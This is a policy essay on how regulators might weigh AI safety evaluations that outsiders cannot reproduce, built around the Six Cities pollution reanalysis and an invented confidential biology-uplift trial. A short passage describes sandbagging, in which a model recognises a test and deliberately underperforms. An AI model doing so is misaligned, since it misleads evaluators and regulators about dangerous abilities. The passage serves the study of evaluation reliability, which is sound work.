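Regulators outside AI have argued for decades about studies whose data they can't publish. The Harvard Six Cities study, which Douglas Dockery and colleagues published in 1993, followed about 8,000 American adults for 14 to 16 years. Adjusted for smoking and other factors, death rates were 26 percent higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) relied on the study when it tightened air standards in 1997. Industry groups and members of Congress demanded the data,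 but the researchers had promised the participants confidentiality.

The solution was to give an outside team access to the confidential records. The Health Effects Institute, which is funded by both the EPA and carmakers, chose independent researchers led by Daniel Krewski. They checked samples of the original questionnaires and death certificates, reproduced the 26 percent, and corrected a small error in the follow-up records, which raised the figure to 28. They then tried many other statistical models and still found a link between pollution and deaths. The team published its report in 2000, seven years after the original paper.

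The Office of Management and Budget's 2002 information-quality guidelines require federal agencies that publish influential scientific information to be open enough about data and methods for qualified outsiders to reproduce it. Where privacy, trade secrets or other compelling interests prevent this, agencies must apply and document "especially rigorous robustness checks", which involve trying other reasonable analyses. They must still disclose their sources, methods and assumptions.

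Two other parts of the guidelines would suit AI evaluations well. The guidelines define reproducibility as getting substantially the same result within an acceptable degree of imprecision, and they allow less imprecision when the information matters more. They also let agencies work out with scientists which types of original data can realistically meet a reproducibility requirement. Paskov and colleagues suggested much the same for AI 22 years later.

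The EPA tried a tougher approach in 2018, when it proposed requiring public access to the data behind the most important studies of how harm rises with exposure. The final rule, from January 2021, only required the agency to give greater consideration to studies whose data outsiders could obtain, and it let the administrator make exceptions. Critics objected that the rule would push aside studies such as Six Cities because participants' medical records are private.

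The rule lasted less than a month. On 27 January 2021 a federal judge in Montana, Brian Morris, ruled that it was too substantive to take effect without the usual waiting period. The EPA, by then under a new administration, asked him to strike the rule down, and he did so on 1 February because the law the agency had relied on allowed only internal procedural rules. The court did not decide whether an agency may give less weight to a study because its data are private, so the case is a weak precedent for either side.

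President Trump's executive order *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, of May 2025, lists nine qualities of good science, with reproducibility first. It directs agencies to publish the data and models behind influential information, subject to exceptions for national security, privacy and business secrets. The order binds federal agencies, not AI developers, though NIST's announcement of its benchmark guidance uses the phrase "gold-standard science". It also discourages agencies from relying on "overly precautionary assumptions". By contrast, one of the EU Code's recitals endorses the precautionary principle, particularly for risks that the available science can't yet fully assess.

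### A confidential biology trial

To illustrate the choice between policies, suppose a developer wants to release a model and has run a trial with 400 beginners in biology. They worked on harmless laboratory tasks that resemble the steps in making a dangerous virus. Half had the internet and the model, and half had only the internet. The developer has promised stronger safeguards if the model doubles the success rate. In the group with the model 22 people finished, compared with 20 in the other group, and the developer reports that the model gives no uplift.

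The success rate with the model was 1.1 times the rate without it, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.62 to 1.95. A trial of this size has about an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling from 10 to 20 percent. The result is therefore fairly good evidence against a doubling, but "no uplift" overstates it because a 90 percent increase would still fit the data.

Nobody outside the developer can reproduce the trial. The developer keeps the task list secret because it would help someone who wanted to make the virus, and the 400 participants can't repeat the trial as beginners. But the developer could now show the task list, the measurements and the chat logs to a few trusted people.

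In the opposite case, where 40 people with the model finished instead of 22, the rate would have doubled, with an interval from 1.2 to 3.3.

### Giving the result no weight

A regulator could refuse to consider results that nobody outside the company can reproduce. Developers largely decide how easily others can check their tests, and a company that gets full credit for a secret result has no reason to make it checkable. If regulators ignored secret results, the company might invite an outside evaluator before testing began. The rule would also be simple, and developers couldn't argue their way out of it.

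The effect of setting a result aside depends on who has the burden of proof. Under Measure 4.2 of the Code, developers may proceed only if they have determined that the risks are acceptable, so if the trial doesn't count, the hypothetical developer needs other evidence before it can sell the model. Where the law instead requires the government to prove that a model is dangerous, ignoring the trial changes nothing and the release goes ahead.

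The rule is much worse when the result is a warning. A regulator that has to ignore 22 successes because outsiders can't repeat the trial also has to ignore 40. Critics of the EPA's rule feared this because the private data in that dispute supported stricter pollution limits. If the government bears the burden of proof, a developer could protect itself by keeping its most alarming tests secret.

A public multiple-choice test about viruses is easy to reproduce, but a laboratory trial is closer to the real danger. If only reproducible results count, developers will spend their money on the multiple-choice test. The argument that discounting irreproducible results gives developers an incentive to disclose more seems sound where secrecy is a choice, as with an undisclosed benchmark of coding skill, but it is weak where repetition is impossible.

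### Accepting it with a justification and other checks

The guidelines of 2002 suggest a different course. The developer would have to explain, for each part of the trial, why outsiders can't repeat it, and then put something in its place. For the invented trial, a regulator might ask for the following:

- a plan with a reliable date from before recruitment, including the main outcome and the rules for excluding people
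- an outside statistician who recalculates the result from the raw measurements and tries other reasonable analyses
- a biologist with clearance who judges whether the secret tasks are a fair stand-in for the dangerous ones
- an outside reader for a random sample of the chat logs, and many more than five of them
- a public statement from these people about what they saw and what they could not see.

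None of them repeats the trial, but they could easily change its conclusion. Suppose the statistician discovers that the group with the model originally had 215 members. The developer left out 15 who missed sessions, although five of those finished the tasks anyway. With all 15 included, the group has 27 successes out of 215, and the ratio rises to 1.26, with an interval from 0.73 to 2.17, so the trial no longer rules out a doubling.

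The chat logs could matter even more. If they show that the model's safety filters blocked half of the participants' questions, the trial measured the model with its safeguards on. Someone who can get around the filters might gain far more from the model than the participants did.

Justifications could become a formality. Almost any biology trial has a sensitive protocol, so a busy official may accept that reason from everyone. It would help to ask separately whether a repeat is impossible, uninformative or merely closed to outsiders, since the developer controls only the last. A developer that cites secrecy should have to say who has seen the material in place of outsiders.

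The checks also depend on people whom the public can't check. Giving them access is not enough, as the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) states. An evaluator who spends a week with the data and then publishes one vague paragraph adds little. The Six Cities reanalysis persuaded many people because the team published its methods in detail and both sides of the dispute had funded the work. Nothing comparable exists for AI biology trials, although a fund supported by several developers and a government could work similarly.

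Speed is the hardest problem. The Six Cities study was not reanalyzed for seven years, and few AI models stay on sale for even two. A statistician who has the data from the start should be able to recalculate one trial in days, so the regulator would have to require that access before the trial, not after a dispute. The record-keeping duty in New York's 2025 bill would have helped by making developers keep the records needed for a later check, at little cost and without revealing secrets.

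### Asking more of results that reassure

A regulator could also act quickly on a plausible warning but accept a reassuring result only after strict checks. One reason is that a false alarm only delays a useful product, whereas false reassurance can give millions of people access to a dangerous model.

One verified success can also establish that a model has a dangerous ability, while repeated failures can only make that less likely. Common faults such as a poor prompt, a short time limit or an untrained participant will make results more reassuring, because the model looks less capable. Sandbagging, in which a model recognises a test and deliberately underperforms, has the same effect. Uuk quotes METR's warning that its setup for testing OpenAI's o3 was "not robust to sandbagging by the model".

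Then there is the developer's interest. A company usually gains from reporting that its model is safe and loses from reporting the opposite. Some arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose that before the trial the regulator sees a 20 percent chance that the model doubles beginners' success and an 80 percent chance that it does nothing. The trial detects a real doubling 80 percent of the time and wrongly reports uplift from a harmless model 2.5 percent of the time. The table gives the chance that the model is dangerous after each result, depending on what the regulator suspects about trials that nobody can check:

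| Suspicion about such trials | Chance of danger after "no uplift" | Chance of danger after "uplift" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 89% |
| One in five would report "no uplift" whatever happened | 8% | 89% |
| One in five would report "uplift" whatever happened | 5% | 49% |

If the regulator suspects a bias towards good news, it has reason to discount a reassuring result but not a warning. A company that always reports "no uplift" from its flawed trials never issues a false warning, so any warning it does issue must come from a sound trial.

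The difference between 5 and 8 percent can change the regulator's decision. If releasing a dangerous model is 15 times as bad as holding back a harmless one, the regulator should allow the release only when the chance of danger is below 1 in 16, or about 6 percent. The model could then be released on the strength of the checked trial, which leaves a 5 percent chance of danger, but not the unchecked one, which leaves 8 percent. All these inputs are guesses, and a different starting probability would change every figure in the table, but the asymmetry doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

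The best objection, in the last row of the table, is that some sources gain from a warning. A developer may exaggerate how dangerous its model is because a dangerous model sounds powerful, which attracts customers and investors. A company may also publish alarming results about a rival's open-weight model, or favour rules that smaller competitors can't afford. When the source gains from a warning, the regulator should check it as carefully as it would check a reassurance from a source that gains from reassuring. The regulator should therefore ask which error would benefit the source. For a developer's report on its own unreleased model, that will usually be false reassurance.

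A lower bar for warnings might also discourage developers from testing for problems. If a single alarming trial can stop a release, the safest course for a company is to run no trial, or a small one that is unlikely to find anything. The asymmetric policy therefore works only if developers must test and the tests must meet a minimum standard. The Code requires developers to test and to use the latest methods for drawing out a model's abilities.

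Some results are neither clearly reassuring nor clearly alarming. The invented trial is reassuring about a doubling of successes, but a regulator who had expected no beginner to finish the tasks might be alarmed that 20 people did so with only the internet. A warning that rests on a statistical comparison, such as 40 successes against 20, is also less conclusive than a single verified case, because another trial could find no difference. Such a warning justifies caution while somebody checks it, but not a permanent verdict.

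Three of the Code's provisions already make it harder to conclude that a model is safe, but not that it is dangerous. Its safety margin has to allow for the possibility that testers failed to draw out a model's full abilities. A developer that can't find a qualified outside evaluator has to count the missing evaluation as extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) allows less advanced methods only where they can "conclusively" rule out a systemic risk. A US agency that followed the 2025 order would have more trouble defending this asymmetry, unless it could show that its assumptions were realistic.

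For the invented trial, the policies lead to these decisions:

| Policy | 22 successes with the model, 20 without | 40 successes with the model, 20 without |
|---|---|---|
| No weight | Decide on other evidence; if there is none, the burden of proof decides | The same, so the regulator ignores the warning |
| Justification and other checks | Accept the evidence against a doubling if the checks hold up | Accept the warning if the checks hold up, and do nothing until then |
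| More for reassurance | No release without stronger safeguards until strict checks are complete | Stronger safeguards at once, checks afterwards |

The policies of checking and of asymmetry are easy to combine, and together they look better than either alone. The same people can run the same checks on both results, since a careless trial can mislead in either direction. But the precautions taken during the checks should differ. The developer can add safeguards today and remove them next month if the warning turns out to be wrong, but it can't take back a model that others have already downloaded.
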